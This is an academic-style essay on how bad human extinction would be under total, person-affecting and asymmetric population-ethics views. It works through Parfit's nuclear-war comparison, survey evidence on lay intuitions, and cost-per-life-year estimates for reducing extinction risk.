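# How Bad Human Extinction Is on Person-Affecting and Asymmetric Views

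## What the question is and which views answer it

Almost everyone agrees that a catastrophe that killed every living person would be terrible. Philosophers disagree about why, and especially about how much it matters that the people who would have lived afterwards will never exist. On some theories, their absence is by far the worst thing about extinction. On others, it is no loss, because a person who never exists cannot lose anything, and extinction is bad only because of what happens to people who are alive. On some theories, the miserable lives in a longer human history would count against it, but the happy ones would not count in its favor. Some critics think that anyone who holds such a theory ought to welcome extinction.

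The ethics of human extinction is a young subject. According to Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, almost nobody in the West thought human extinction possible before the 19th century, because people saw nature as a complete chain of beings that could not lose a link, and because Christian doctrine promised a different ending. In 1981 McMahan, in *Problems of Population Theory*, asked what moral reasons there are, if any, for trying to secure the indefinite survival of the human race. Torres dates systematic work on the alternatives only to about 2015. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, examines McMahan's explanation of the common intuition that extinction would be the worst outcome of all, and finds that explanation incomplete.

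### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct, with whatever death and suffering it involves, from the state of being extinct, in which there are no more people. The word "extinction" covers both, so two people who agree that extinction by pandemic would be bad might mean different things. One might mean only the suffering and early deaths of roughly eight billion people. The other might agree that these are bad but think it worse that a vast number of later people would never live.

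Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die, many of them horribly and before their time, even if humanity does not go extinct. The difference seems to be that others will survive them, which suggests that the deaths are not all that makes extinction bad. This is an objection to simply counting deaths, because a longer history contains more of them. It has less force against counting what death takes away, since a person who dies at 40 in a catastrophe may lose decades they would otherwise have had. The natural unit for the harm of extinction is therefore the life-year, one year of life for one person.

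The harms of going extinct can be separated from the state of being extinct. A plague that killed most people but spared enough to rebuild would have much of the horror of going extinct without the extinction. Alternatively, everyone might freely decide to have no children. Nobody would die early, the last generation would grow old, and after a century or so there would be no people. A real last generation might well suffer from being the last. Handfield argues in *A good exit* that the strongest reasons for prolonging the species will come from the attachments and projects of the final few generations. But frustrated projects are bad for living people, so they belong to the process, and we can imagine a last generation that does not mind.

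"Human" is no clearer than "extinction". Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word "humanity" in many ways, with no evident agreement on its meaning. In the narrow sense that Torres describes, human extinction is the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. In the broad sense, humanity includes any successors, even nonbiological ones, so the species could disappear without human extinction. Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms but with billions of minds that run on computers, were originally copied from scanned human beings and are still much like us. Many people would value that future very differently from an empty one. The simplest case for comparing theories is therefore one in which humans leave no successors of any kind and other animals are not counted.

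### A worked example

Judging how bad extinction would be also requires comparing it with an alternative. Mogensen borrows a case from McMahan in which a bus kills a young person who absentmindedly steps off the curb. If the crash had been just short of fatal, the victim might have lived a few more weeks with terrible injuries, and compared with those weeks, the death looks like a small loss. McMahan instead compares the death with what would have happened without the crash, keeping the rest of the person's past the same. Mogensen recommends doing the same for extinction by comparing it with a history in which its cause never operates, rather than one in which the cause strikes slightly later or less severely.

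The following figures are stipulated for easy arithmetic and are not forecasts. Eight billion people are alive, and each has 40 good years left, for a total of 320 billion life-years. Each of those years is worth +1. If humanity continues, 100 billion more people will live for 70 years each. Ninety-nine percent of them will have good lives, also worth +1 per year. The other 1 percent, a billion people, will have lives so bad that each year is worth −1. Extinction can happen either because a sudden catastrophe kills everyone at once or because nobody has children and everyone now alive lives out the full 40 years.

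| Outcome | Life-years left to the 8 billion alive now | Later life-years at +1 | Later life-years at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity continues | 320 billion | 6,930 billion | 70 billion |
| Sudden catastrophe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody has children | 320 billion | 0 | 0 |

The table leaves out any pain or terror in the catastrophe and any loneliness in the childless world. Both would matter in reality and would be easy to add.

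### Whose welfare counts

Existing people are those alive at the time of the choice. Necessary people are those who exist or will exist whichever option the chooser takes. Merely possible people are those who could have existed but, given what the chooser does, never do. In a choice between letting humanity continue and destroying it at once, the eight billion people alive now are both existing and necessary. The 100 billion future people are not necessary, because they will exist if humanity continues but not if it is destroyed. If it is destroyed, they are merely possible people.

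Existing people and necessary people need not be the same. If someone is deciding today whether to avert a danger two centuries off, some people born in the meantime may exist whatever she decides. Those people are necessary although none of them is alive yet. In practice such people are rarer than one might expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that delaying conception by a split second would very probably have produced a different child, so almost any large policy changes who is born in later generations.

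None of these distinctions matters on the total view, on which an outcome is better the greater its sum of welfare. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, writes the value of an outcome as the number of people who ever live multiplied by their average lifetime welfare. The sum needs a zero point, usually the level at which a life becomes worth living. Adding a life above that level without affecting anyone else makes the outcome better, whoever the new person is. Greaves and Ord conclude that, other things being equal, the continuation and expansion of humanity are extremely important on the total view. By contrast, they say these matter relatively little on the view that ranks outcomes by average welfare. A theory that disregards who exists therefore makes extinction enormously bad only if it also gives value to the number of people who live.

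Person-affecting views start from the idea that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. The strictest common statement of this idea comes from Derek Parfit's unfinished essay *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017). Under its Narrow Telic Principle, one outcome cannot be worse than another if it is worse for no one. The Narrow Deontic Principle applies the same test to conduct, so an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one. Together they imply that if we all chose to have no children, and so ended human history, that would be neither worse nor wrong. Parfit thought both principles were deeply mistaken, but conceded that the mistake is not obvious.

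Parfit's main case against the narrow principles concerns when to conceive a child, not extinction. Clare can conceive a child now, who will have a disease and die at 40, or wait two months and conceive a different child, who will live to 80. The first child's life would be well worth living, and that child would never exist if Clare waited, so conceiving now is worse for no one. Most people still believe that Clare ought to wait. Anyone who agrees has to give up the principles, at least as fully general claims.

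That does not show that the 100 billion missing lives make extinction worse. Clare is choosing between two possible children, so the number of people is the same either way. Parfit separately asks whether it would in itself be better if more people existed, and observes that some people who are sure about Clare's case are undecided about this. One can consistently hold that if there are going to be future people, it is better that they be the happier ones, and also that there need not be any.

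Other person-affecting views are defined directly by whose welfare matters. On the present-people view, only the welfare of people alive now counts. Greaves finds few if any serious defenders of this view, and shows why with two possible futures that have equal populations, made up entirely of people not yet born. Everyone's life is bliss in one future and hell in the other, but on the present-people view the two are equally good. A related view gives weight to all necessary people, meaning those who will exist whatever anyone does, including those not yet alive. It has had more support. Greaves cites the philosopher David Heyd as an advocate and Peter Singer as a sympathetic commentator. The two views differ only when some necessary people are not yet alive. There are no such people in the worked example, so both views count the same eight billion people.

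### Making people happy and making happy people

The best-known statement of the person-affecting outlook is Jan Narveson's from 1973, quoted by Greaves: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." The idea goes back to his *Utilitarianism and new generations* (1967), where he answered the stock objection that utilitarianism would oblige us to produce as many children as possible so long as their happiness exceeded their misery. He replied that a calculation of utility presupposes the people whose happiness is in question. Therefore, the fact that a new person would be happy is no reason by itself to create them, but the fact that they would be miserable is a reason not to, because somebody would suffer that misery if it came about.

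The formula contains the claim, now known as neutrality, that adding a good life makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Greaves, following John Broome, shows that this cannot mean the outcomes are equally good. If it did, adding one person at welfare level 5 to a population would produce an outcome exactly as good as the original, and so would adding the same person at level 100. The two enlarged outcomes would then be equally good, although they contain the same people and the second is far better for the added person and worse for nobody. Defenders of neutrality therefore have to say that an outcome with the extra person and one without can fail to be equally good even though neither is better.

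The Asymmetry combines neutrality with the claim that creating a miserable life makes things worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the name to McMahan. This version is about which outcomes are better. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, states a version about duty, on which there is no moral requirement to create happy people in virtue of their happiness, but there is a requirement not to create miserable ones. Someone could accept the duty version without the first, by holding that a happier, larger world would be better but that nobody has a duty to bring it about. The first version bears directly on how bad extinction would be, because that is a question about outcomes.

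Many people find both halves of the Asymmetry plausible, but it is harder to explain them together. If a miserable child's existence can make the world worse, defenders need to explain why a happy child's existence cannot make it better, and critics suspect that no explanation exists. The narrow principle does not explain this on its own, because it only states a condition that an outcome must meet to be worse. It implies the first half, that failing to create a happy person makes nothing worse. To get the second half from it, one must also hold that a miserable life can be worse for the person who lives it than never existing.

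### Three families of answers

Torres sorts answers to the extinction question into three families. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it comes about is bad. On further-loss views, extinction involves a loss beyond the harm done in bringing it about. On pro-extinctionist views, being extinct would be better than humanity's continued existence, even if every likely way of going extinct is terrible. Torres has also applied this division to extinction by artificial superintelligence.

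The present-people view and Narveson's position are both equivalence views. Both can imply that a catastrophe would be an immense evil, but that there is nothing bad about a childless world whose last inhabitants are content. Torres also holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications.

The total view is the standard further-loss view, but not the only one. Mogensen describes philosophers who think survival matters because it conserves humanity, an existing thing of value, and who don't appeal to the number of happy lives to come. Owen Clifton, in an abstract posted by Queen's University, looks for a non-utilitarian explanation because a dystopia might contain more net happiness than a utopia, yet only the loss of the utopia seems terrible.

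David Benatar is the most prominent contemporary pro-extinctionist. In a passage that Mogensen quotes, Benatar writes that it would be better "if there were no more people", and no more conscious life. In his view, the acceptable way to bring this about is for people to stop having children, and he does not recommend killing anyone.

These families classify verdicts on extinction, and a theory of welfare does not always determine which verdict its holder should reach. The total view supports a further-loss verdict only if future lives would be good on balance, and it would favor extinction if the future were bad enough. Handfield similarly argues that impartial reasons to prolong the species are liable to reverse over time.

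The Asymmetry is even harder to classify. Critics infer that it makes extinction desirable, because future misery would count against continuing and future happiness would have no weight. Some defenders reply with greedy neutrality, on which added good lives can cancel something bad. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry may also value humanity's survival on other grounds, as Johann Frick does, and so hold a further-loss view without giving any weight to the happiness of people who would otherwise never live.

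## The total view and Parfit's comparison of 99 and 100 percent deaths

The best-known argument that extinction involves a further loss appears at the end of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. The 99 percent war is worse than peace, and the 100 percent war is worse still. He asks which of these two differences is greater. He expects most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99 percent war, which accounts for nearly all the deaths, but he believes the difference between 99 and 100 percent is "very much greater".

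His reason is that most of civilization's history may still be ahead. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole of that possible history took one day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second. If anyone survives the war, the rest of that history may still happen.

### Parfit's two grounds

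Parfit thought that two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who hold the total view and measure welfare by happiness, would say that destroying humanity is bad because it would enormously reduce the possible sum of happiness. Parfit cites the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought that destroying humanity would be by far the greatest of all conceivable crimes. The other group sees little value in the mere sum of happiness and cares about what Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress toward a just worldwide community. They would regard extinction as extremely bad because the highest achievements of these kinds would come in future centuries.

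Later writers often keep only one of these grounds. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Derek Parfit* explains Parfit's verdict entirely by the generations who would never be born, and credits the argument with leading many effective altruists to work on extinction risk. Coghlan, in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, thinks Parfit was mainly concerned with progress in moral philosophy. Parfit did think ethics had the most room to improve, because many people had studied it systematically without religion only since about 1960. Coghlan finds this focus too parochial and would add literature, architecture, law, medicine and much else.

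The appeal to achievement does not require counting happy lives. A stable population of a few million could keep producing science and art for a very long time, and someone who valued these things could accept Parfit's verdict while denying that an extra happy person makes the world better. But the appeal does require that achievements matter apart from what they do for anyone. Coghlan reports that the utilitarian R. M. Hare objected to this, regarding such goods as mere ideals, valuable only to beings that have preferences or interests. Whether humanity itself has this kind of impersonal value is a separate question.

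Parfit did not accept the total view. He rejected classical utilitarianism because it implies what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large population with very good lives would be worse than some much larger population whose lives were barely worth living. He was looking for a better theory of beneficence but admitted in the same chapter that he had not found one. He was therefore more confident that extinction would be uniquely bad than he was in any general theory explaining why.

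In the same chapter, Parfit also rejected the idea that the value of quantity has an upper limit within any one period. He argued that this view has absurd implications if it puts no matching limit on the badness of suffering. Even if he was wrong, such a limit would do little to reduce the badness of extinction, because it would apply separately to each period and extinction eliminates all the later ones. In his last essay, he still thought it would likely be "very much worse" if there were no future people, because of what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years.

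### The comparison in life-years

In the worked example, a war that kills 99 percent of eight billion people kills 7.92 billion. Each of them loses 40 good years, for a total of 316.8 billion life-years. Suppose that the 80 million survivors keep their 40 good years and that humanity recovers completely, so that 100 billion people still live later, with the same mixture of good and bad lives as in peace. These later people will be different individuals from those who would have lived without the war. That makes no difference on the total view, and the present-people view does not count later people at all. On both views, the loss from the war is therefore 316.8 billion life-years.

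If the war also kills the last 80 million people, they lose 3.2 billion life-years. On the present-people view, that is the entire additional loss. On the total view, the loss also includes later lives, which would have contained 6,930 billion good life-years and 70 billion bad ones, a net 6,860 billion.

| Difference between outcomes | Loss on the present-people view | Loss on the total view |
|---|---|---|
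| Peace and the 99 percent war | 316.8 billion life-years | 316.8 billion life-years |
| The 99 percent war and the 100 percent war | 3.2 billion life-years | 6,863.2 billion life-years |

On the present-people view, the difference between peace and 99 percent deaths is 99 times the difference between 99 and 100 percent deaths. On the total view, the second difference is almost 22 times the first. The two sides disagree about whether later lives count, even if they agree on how many people would die and how long humanity would otherwise last.

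The total view can support Parfit even if the future is not astronomically long. In this example, the second difference is greater if the later lives are worth more than 313.6 billion life-years. About 4.6 billion later people would be enough, which is little more than half the number alive now.

The assumption of full recovery matters more. If the 99 percent war permanently damaged the future, some of the loss listed under extinction in the table would already have happened. Even on the total view, the first difference would be the greater one if the war destroyed more than about 48 percent of the later value, or if it left a chance of more than about 48 percent that the survivors would have no descendants. Someone who shares Parfit's ethical views might therefore still reject his conclusion because they doubt that 80 million people could rebuild after a nuclear war.

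In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, written during the Cold War, McMahan argued that it would be better for the United States to give up nuclear weapons and rely on nonnuclear defense than to continue deterrence, even though this would make Soviet domination more likely. His central assumption was that ensuring the existence of future generations is of the utmost moral importance, and more important than ensuring that they would not live under Soviet rule. He thought nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination for existing people too, but counting future people makes the difference larger. The larger the difference, the greater the increase in the risk of Soviet domination that one should accept for a given reduction in the risk of war.

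### How many lives the future could hold

One hundred billion later people is a small number for this literature. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, get it by assuming ten billion people per century for only ten centuries. They then suppose that humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years. At the same rate, those ten million centuries would contain 10^17 people. Multiplying by the 0.1 percent chance gives an expected 10^14, or 100 trillion, more than 10,000 times the present population.

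The best-known larger estimates come from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. He estimates that an advanced civilization could use the resources around each star to run 10^42 computer operations per second, and that a human brain performs about 10^17 per second. The whole supercluster could then support about 10^38 simulated human minds at a time. If each of them lives for roughly a century, every century of delay in colonizing the supercluster loses about 10^38 potential lives, or about 10^29 per second. Bostrom also gives a biological estimate for readers who doubt that computers could support human lives. Ten billion people around each star would make 10^23 people, and delay would still lose more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

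Bostrom concludes that utilitarians who hold the total view should put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. By existential risk he means the danger that something will annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything we do now might hasten or delay colonization by years or decades. A catastrophe that prevented colonization would lose the whole period. Even if that period were only a billion years, a 1 percent chance of losing it would be equivalent to a certain delay of 10 million years. Bostrom therefore estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He gives different advice to utilitarians who count only people who exist or will exist, because present people might not live through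 a long delay.

With numbers this large, even very small reductions in risk can look cost-effective. Greaves and colleagues consider a proposed $20 billion asteroid-deflection system that might halve the risk of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. With 100 trillion expected future people, that saves 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each. They concede that this reasoning depends on one's moral view, and write that on a person-affecting view extinction "would not be so bad" and might even be good.

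### Doubts about the totals

Some critics accept the total view but dispute the numbers. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examines a later estimate of Bostrom's in which one billion people live on Earth at a time for another billion years. That makes 10^16 lives of 100 years each, so reducing the risk of extinction by one-millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that this calculation uses the risk over the whole billion years. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to get the risk down to about two in a million per century. Many of those who worry most about extinction put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 percent. The small reduction in total risk therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century, most of it in centuries that nobody alive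 can do much about.

Thorstad's second objection is that preventing one catastrophe leaves humanity exposed to all the others. If the total risk of extinction is 1 percent in every century, humanity will survive another 99 centuries on average, but if it is 20 percent, humanity will survive only four. People who think the risk is very high should therefore expect less benefit from removing any single danger, unless they also think the risk will soon fall and stay low.

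The effect on cost estimates is large. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion program that would reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 percent of its original level. In one of their models, the cost was $18 to $50 per life-year. Thorstad gets $7,100 to $20,000 when he assumes a total extinction risk of 20 percent per century, and $35,000 to $100,000 when he also assumes that the program reduces the risk only in the present century. He estimates that the best global health charities can save a life-year for about $100.

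Parfit's comparison still holds after these corrections. Four more centuries with ten billion people alive at a time would contain 4,000 billion life-years, and in the worked example the loss of the future outweighs the deaths in the 99 percent war once that future contains more than about 314 billion. But the corrections weaken the inference from "extinction would be extraordinarily bad" to "a small effort against extinction is extraordinarily valuable", which needs further assumptions about what the effort can achieve.

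Population may also fall, and Thorstad notes that standard demographic models give a significant chance that it will drop well below one billion. At the extreme, *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) extends recent changes in the ratio of young children to adults of childbearing age and projects extinction in 2394. Projecting a five-year trend over nearly four centuries seems unwise, but the result shows how sensitive totals are to assumptions about births. A longer future also need not be a good one. *On the prospects of longtermism* presents the view that a future better than nonexistence is hard to maintain, because good things tend not to last without continued effort and bad things are liable to be greater than good ones. In the worked example, the total view would stop supporting Parfit if nearly half of the later people had bad lives, and would favor extinction over recovery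 if the share were sufficiently higher.

Extinction may also not deserve special priority, even among people who care about the long run. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* discusses a model in which governments already spend on each danger in proportion to the present lives they can save. Extra money then does the most good where the share of future lives at stake is largest relative to the share of present lives. Extinction would eliminate 100 percent of each, giving a ratio of 1. A disaster that killed 1 percent of people now and permanently reduced the later population by 2 percent would have a ratio of 2. On the total view, extinction is bad because it prevents future lives, which other events can also do.

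All these disputes are about the size or sign of a quantity that matters on the total view. They make no difference to someone who gives no weight to adding happy lives, since 10^38 times zero is zero. Thorstad remarks that neutrality may succeed even against astronomical numbers.

### How people answer Parfit's question

Parfit's prediction about what most people believe went untested for 35 years, until Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 Oxford students a version of his question for *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and had it kill 80 percent of people instead of 99 percent so that recovery would seem more plausible. By number of deaths, the difference between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying is four times the difference between 80 and 100 percent dying, compared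 with 99 times in Parfit's version.

Participants first ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked the absence of a catastrophe best and everyone dying worst then judged which difference was greater. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80 and 100 percent dying.

Each participant saw one version of the question. In one variant, the catastrophe killed zebras. In another, it made 80 or 100 percent of people sterile and killed nobody. In a third, it still killed people, but participants were asked to remember the long-term consequences, including that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. In the last, participants were told that if humanity survived, it would eventually have a very long future, better than today in every conceivable way, without war, crime or depression.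 Each student saw either the plain version or this last one.

| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Extraordinarily good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

*Share of those who gave the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad, from Schubert and colleagues*

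Parfit was right about most people's first answer. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the immediate victims and neglect what happens later. The zebra version fits this explanation if people feel less strongly about the deaths of zebras. The sterilization version fits it less well, because nobody is killed, yet fewer than half of the participants in either country found extinction uniquely bad, and the increase among Americans was not statistically significant. Some participants may have been thinking of the harm sterility does to living people who want children.

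The reminder made a considerable difference, but it is hard to say exactly why. It includes the claim that humanity could recover from losing 80 percent of its members. Some participants in the plain version may not have assumed this, so the reminder could have changed the outcomes being compared without changing anyone's values. It also draws attention to the future without drawing similar attention to the dead. The version with the extraordinarily good future also mentions that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so participants who read it could have been moved by either of Parfit's grounds.

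In a blog post also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert (2019) concludes that ordinary people's views on how bad extinction is may be relatively unstable, partly because most people have not thought much about it. The paper adds that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is only weak evidence that they are right, since reflective people can share a mistake, and philosophers who have thought about the question for decades still disagree. The instability doesn't favor either side, because if a short reminder can change people's answers, neither their earlier nor their later answers are strong evidence about what is valuable.

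Even with the promise of an extraordinarily good future, 23 percent of the British participants and 33 percent of the Americans still thought the first difference was greater. People who hold a person-affecting view would be expected to answer this way, but the experiment did not establish the participants' reasons. In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, the researchers had asked more directly whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. Those who agreed more strongly were also more likely to call extinction bad, but the correlation was weak.

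The researchers also surveyed 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86 percent found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version, and 95 percent did in the version where the future was extraordinarily good. This confirms that answers to the question reflect a real difference in outlook. The results don't show whether these people chose their cause because of that judgment or came to the judgment through their work.

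In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China but did not repeat Parfit's comparison. Between 66 and 70 percent of participants in three samples thought that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, compared with 78 percent in the 2019 survey. The earlier survey offered only "bad" and "not bad", while the new ones also allowed "neither good nor bad", so the lower figures need not mean that opinions have changed. ORI plans nationally representative surveys and experiments on public attitudes to extinction as part of *The End of the World*, a project that began in May 2025. These could measure public opinion more reliably than the mostly online samples used so far.

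Coleman and colleagues also asked participants why extinction would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. Participants thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they considered extinction bad even if nobody suffered.

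## Counting only the harm to people who are alive

The sudden catastrophe in the worked example destroys 320 billion life-years, equivalent to more than 4.5 billion whole lives of 70 years. Anyone who thinks it is bad for a person to die early can agree that this is an immense loss, whatever they think about the 100 billion people who might have come later. Someone who holds an equivalence view can add that this loss, together with the fear and pain of dying, is enough to justify a good deal of effort to prevent extinction.

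### What death takes away

The total of 320 billion life-years rests on the assumption that people lose something by dying, even painlessly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, perhaps the most influential argument against this assumption comes from Epicurus. On a common reading, he argues that only pleasure and pain can be good or bad for anyone, and that nobody feels anything once dead, so death cannot be bad for the person who dies. Dying may hurt, and fear of death may spoil years of life, but people suffer these harms while they are alive.

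Many of Epicurus's modern opponents, including Thomas Nagel, Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley, reply with the deprivation account, on which death harms people by taking away the good life they would otherwise have had. The size of the harm is the value the person's whole life would have had without this death, minus the value of the life they actually had. If a woman's remaining years would have been agony, the result is negative, and death benefited her. The calculation compares two lives, so it doesn't require her to feel anything after death. Critics ask when she is worse off, since she no longer exists. A defender can answer that the loss concerns her life as a whole and need not have a date.

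This dispute matters more for extinction than for ordinary deaths. If everyone died instantly one night, without warning or pain, the loss would still be 320 billion life-years on the deprivation account, but on Epicurus's view none of the victims would be harmed. An Epicurean can usually say that a painless death is bad because friends and family grieve, but extinction leaves nobody to grieve. Someone who held both Epicurus's view of death and a person-affecting view would therefore have to say that this extinction was not bad at all. Those who count only harm to living people and still think sudden extinction would be terrible need the deprivation account, or something close to it.

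On the same account, the harm depends on what people would have had instead. Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, points out that on strict person-affecting views, extinction is bad if and only if existing people lose more by it than they gain. He imagines people who have a short period of extreme well-being but die early as a result. In the worked example, ten years worth +5 each would be better for everyone than 40 years worth +1 each, so a generation that chose the shorter lives and then died out would be better off. The example is artificial, and no likely catastrophe would bring such a benefit.

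### Lewis's estimate

Effective altruists often assume that reducing the risk of extinction is worthwhile only if the total view is true. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Gregory Lewis (2018) tested this assumption by working out the cost of saving a year of life for someone already alive.

Lewis estimates that the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would have lost 247 billion life-years if they had all died then. Their average age was 38 and world life expectancy was 70.5, so he assumes each would have lost 32.5 years. He calls this method very naive. It probably underestimates the loss, because life expectancy at birth includes people who die in childhood, and someone who has already reached 38 can expect to live past 70.5.

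He then assumes that the risk of extinction is 1 percent over the century, spread evenly, which makes it 1 in 10,000 each year. He also assumes that spending $1 billion a year would lower each year's risk by a hundredth, from 0.0001 to 0.000099, a figure he borrows from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's work on biological risks. That is a reduction of one in a million. One-millionth of 247 billion life-years is 247,000, and $1 billion divided by 247,000 is about $4,000 per life-year.

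Lewis's own result is higher. He entered the uncertain quantities as ranges and ran a simulation, which gave a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per life-year, with a mean of $9,200. Yet the same simulation gave an average risk reduction of about 1.3 in a million and an average saving of about 330,000 life-years. At a total cost of a billion dollars, that is only about $3,000 per life-year.

The likely explanation is that the average of many ratios differs from the ratio of two averages. If the program were equally likely to save 60,000 or 600,000 life-years, it would save 330,000 on average. Each life-year would cost about $16,700 in the first case and $1,700 in the second, for an average of about $9,200. The first case raises the average cost a great deal, although it accounts for only a small share of the years saved. Lewis's simulation used continuous ranges instead of two cases, but the effect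 is the same. Someone who wants to save as many life-years as possible should care about the average number that a billion dollars saves. For that purpose, $3,000 or $4,000 is a better guide than $9,200, so Lewis's headline number understates the program's cost-effectiveness.

Thorstad estimated that the best global health charities cost about $100 per life-year, so extinction prevention would be 40 times as expensive at $4,000 and 92 times as expensive at $9,200. Lewis also thought extinction prevention was unlikely to be the best use of money on a person-affecting view, and said we should be suspicious if it were.

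Reducing extinction risk compares much better with health care in rich countries. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley note that American analysts often cite a limit of $50,000 per quality-adjusted life-year (one year in full health). That figure dates from the 1990s, and adjusting for inflation and economic growth would raise it above $100,000. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has used a range of £20,000 to £30,000. Lewis's life-years are not all years in full health, but he argues that this makes only a modest difference, because the cost would double only if the average survivor were about as badly off as someone with major depression or blindness.

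The comparison with global health depends heavily on two assumptions, the size of the risk and how much spending can reduce it. For the cost per life-year to fall from $4,000 to $100, the product of the two would have to be 40 times as large. This would be the case if the risk were 10 percent per century and a billion dollars a year could reduce it by 4 percent, to 9.6 percent.

Some commenters on the forum version of Lewis's post thought prevention was cheaper still. One assumed a 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within 50 years, and that a billion dollars of safety research would reduce this chance by a hundredth. That comes to $125 per life saved, while Lewis's point estimates imply more than $130,000. Another had used a model in which £5 billion would reduce the risk by one percentage point, at £2 per quality-adjusted life-year, but thought in retrospect that the true cost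 was at least ten or a hundred times higher. Lewis and the first commenter both count only people who are living or soon will be, so the roughly thousandfold gap between their figures comes from a disagreement about facts, which settling population ethics would not remove.

Lewis left out some benefits as well. A program against engineered pandemics would also prevent pandemics that kill a hundred million people. One commenter expected this to be worth more than preventing extinction, because smaller catastrophes are much more likely. Lewis mentions that survivors might live extremely long lives, which would make extinction worse for people already alive.

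Another commenter questioned whether the average year of human life is good at all. If it isn't, the deprivation account implies that painless extinction would benefit most people. Lewis replied that a majority in almost every country in the World Values Survey described themselves as happy. The commenter thought evolution might have disposed people to overrate their lives. That is possible, but the worry applies equally to medicine and road safety, and few people treat it as a reason to doubt that saving lives is good.

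### The case for government spending

In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad), Shulman and Thornley apply similar reasoning to public policy. They see two problems with using the usual argument from future generations to advise a democratic government. Many voters reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future people never existed, and the argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people now for tiny reductions in risk. They therefore ask how much the United States should spend on reducing risk if future generations don't matter at all.

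They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the risk over the next century at 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from nuclear war. The combined risk is at least 17 percent, or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. At least five of every nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

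They propose measures such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, early detection of new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They project that these measures would together cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and judge that they would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by five-ninths of that, so in a population of 330 million Americans, the program would save 181,500 lives in expectation.

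American agencies put a monetary value on such savings by studying how much people will pay, or how much extra pay they demand, for small changes in their risk of death. The lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses is $7 million per life, which makes the program worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7 percent a year then reduces the benefit to $646 billion. About 80 percent of the American life-years saved belong to people alive today, so the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion, still more than the cost. On assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

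The weakest number is the 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that resemble ours as far as we can tell, and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This is an unmeasured judgment. The margin also depends on how one values a life. At $100,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, their total benefit falls to $412 billion, barely above the cost. If only 80 percent of that goes to people now alive, the program would fail a cost-benefit test that counts only them. At $50,000, the total would be about $206 billion. A reduction of 0.5 percentage points would bring the benefit comfortably above the cost in both cases.

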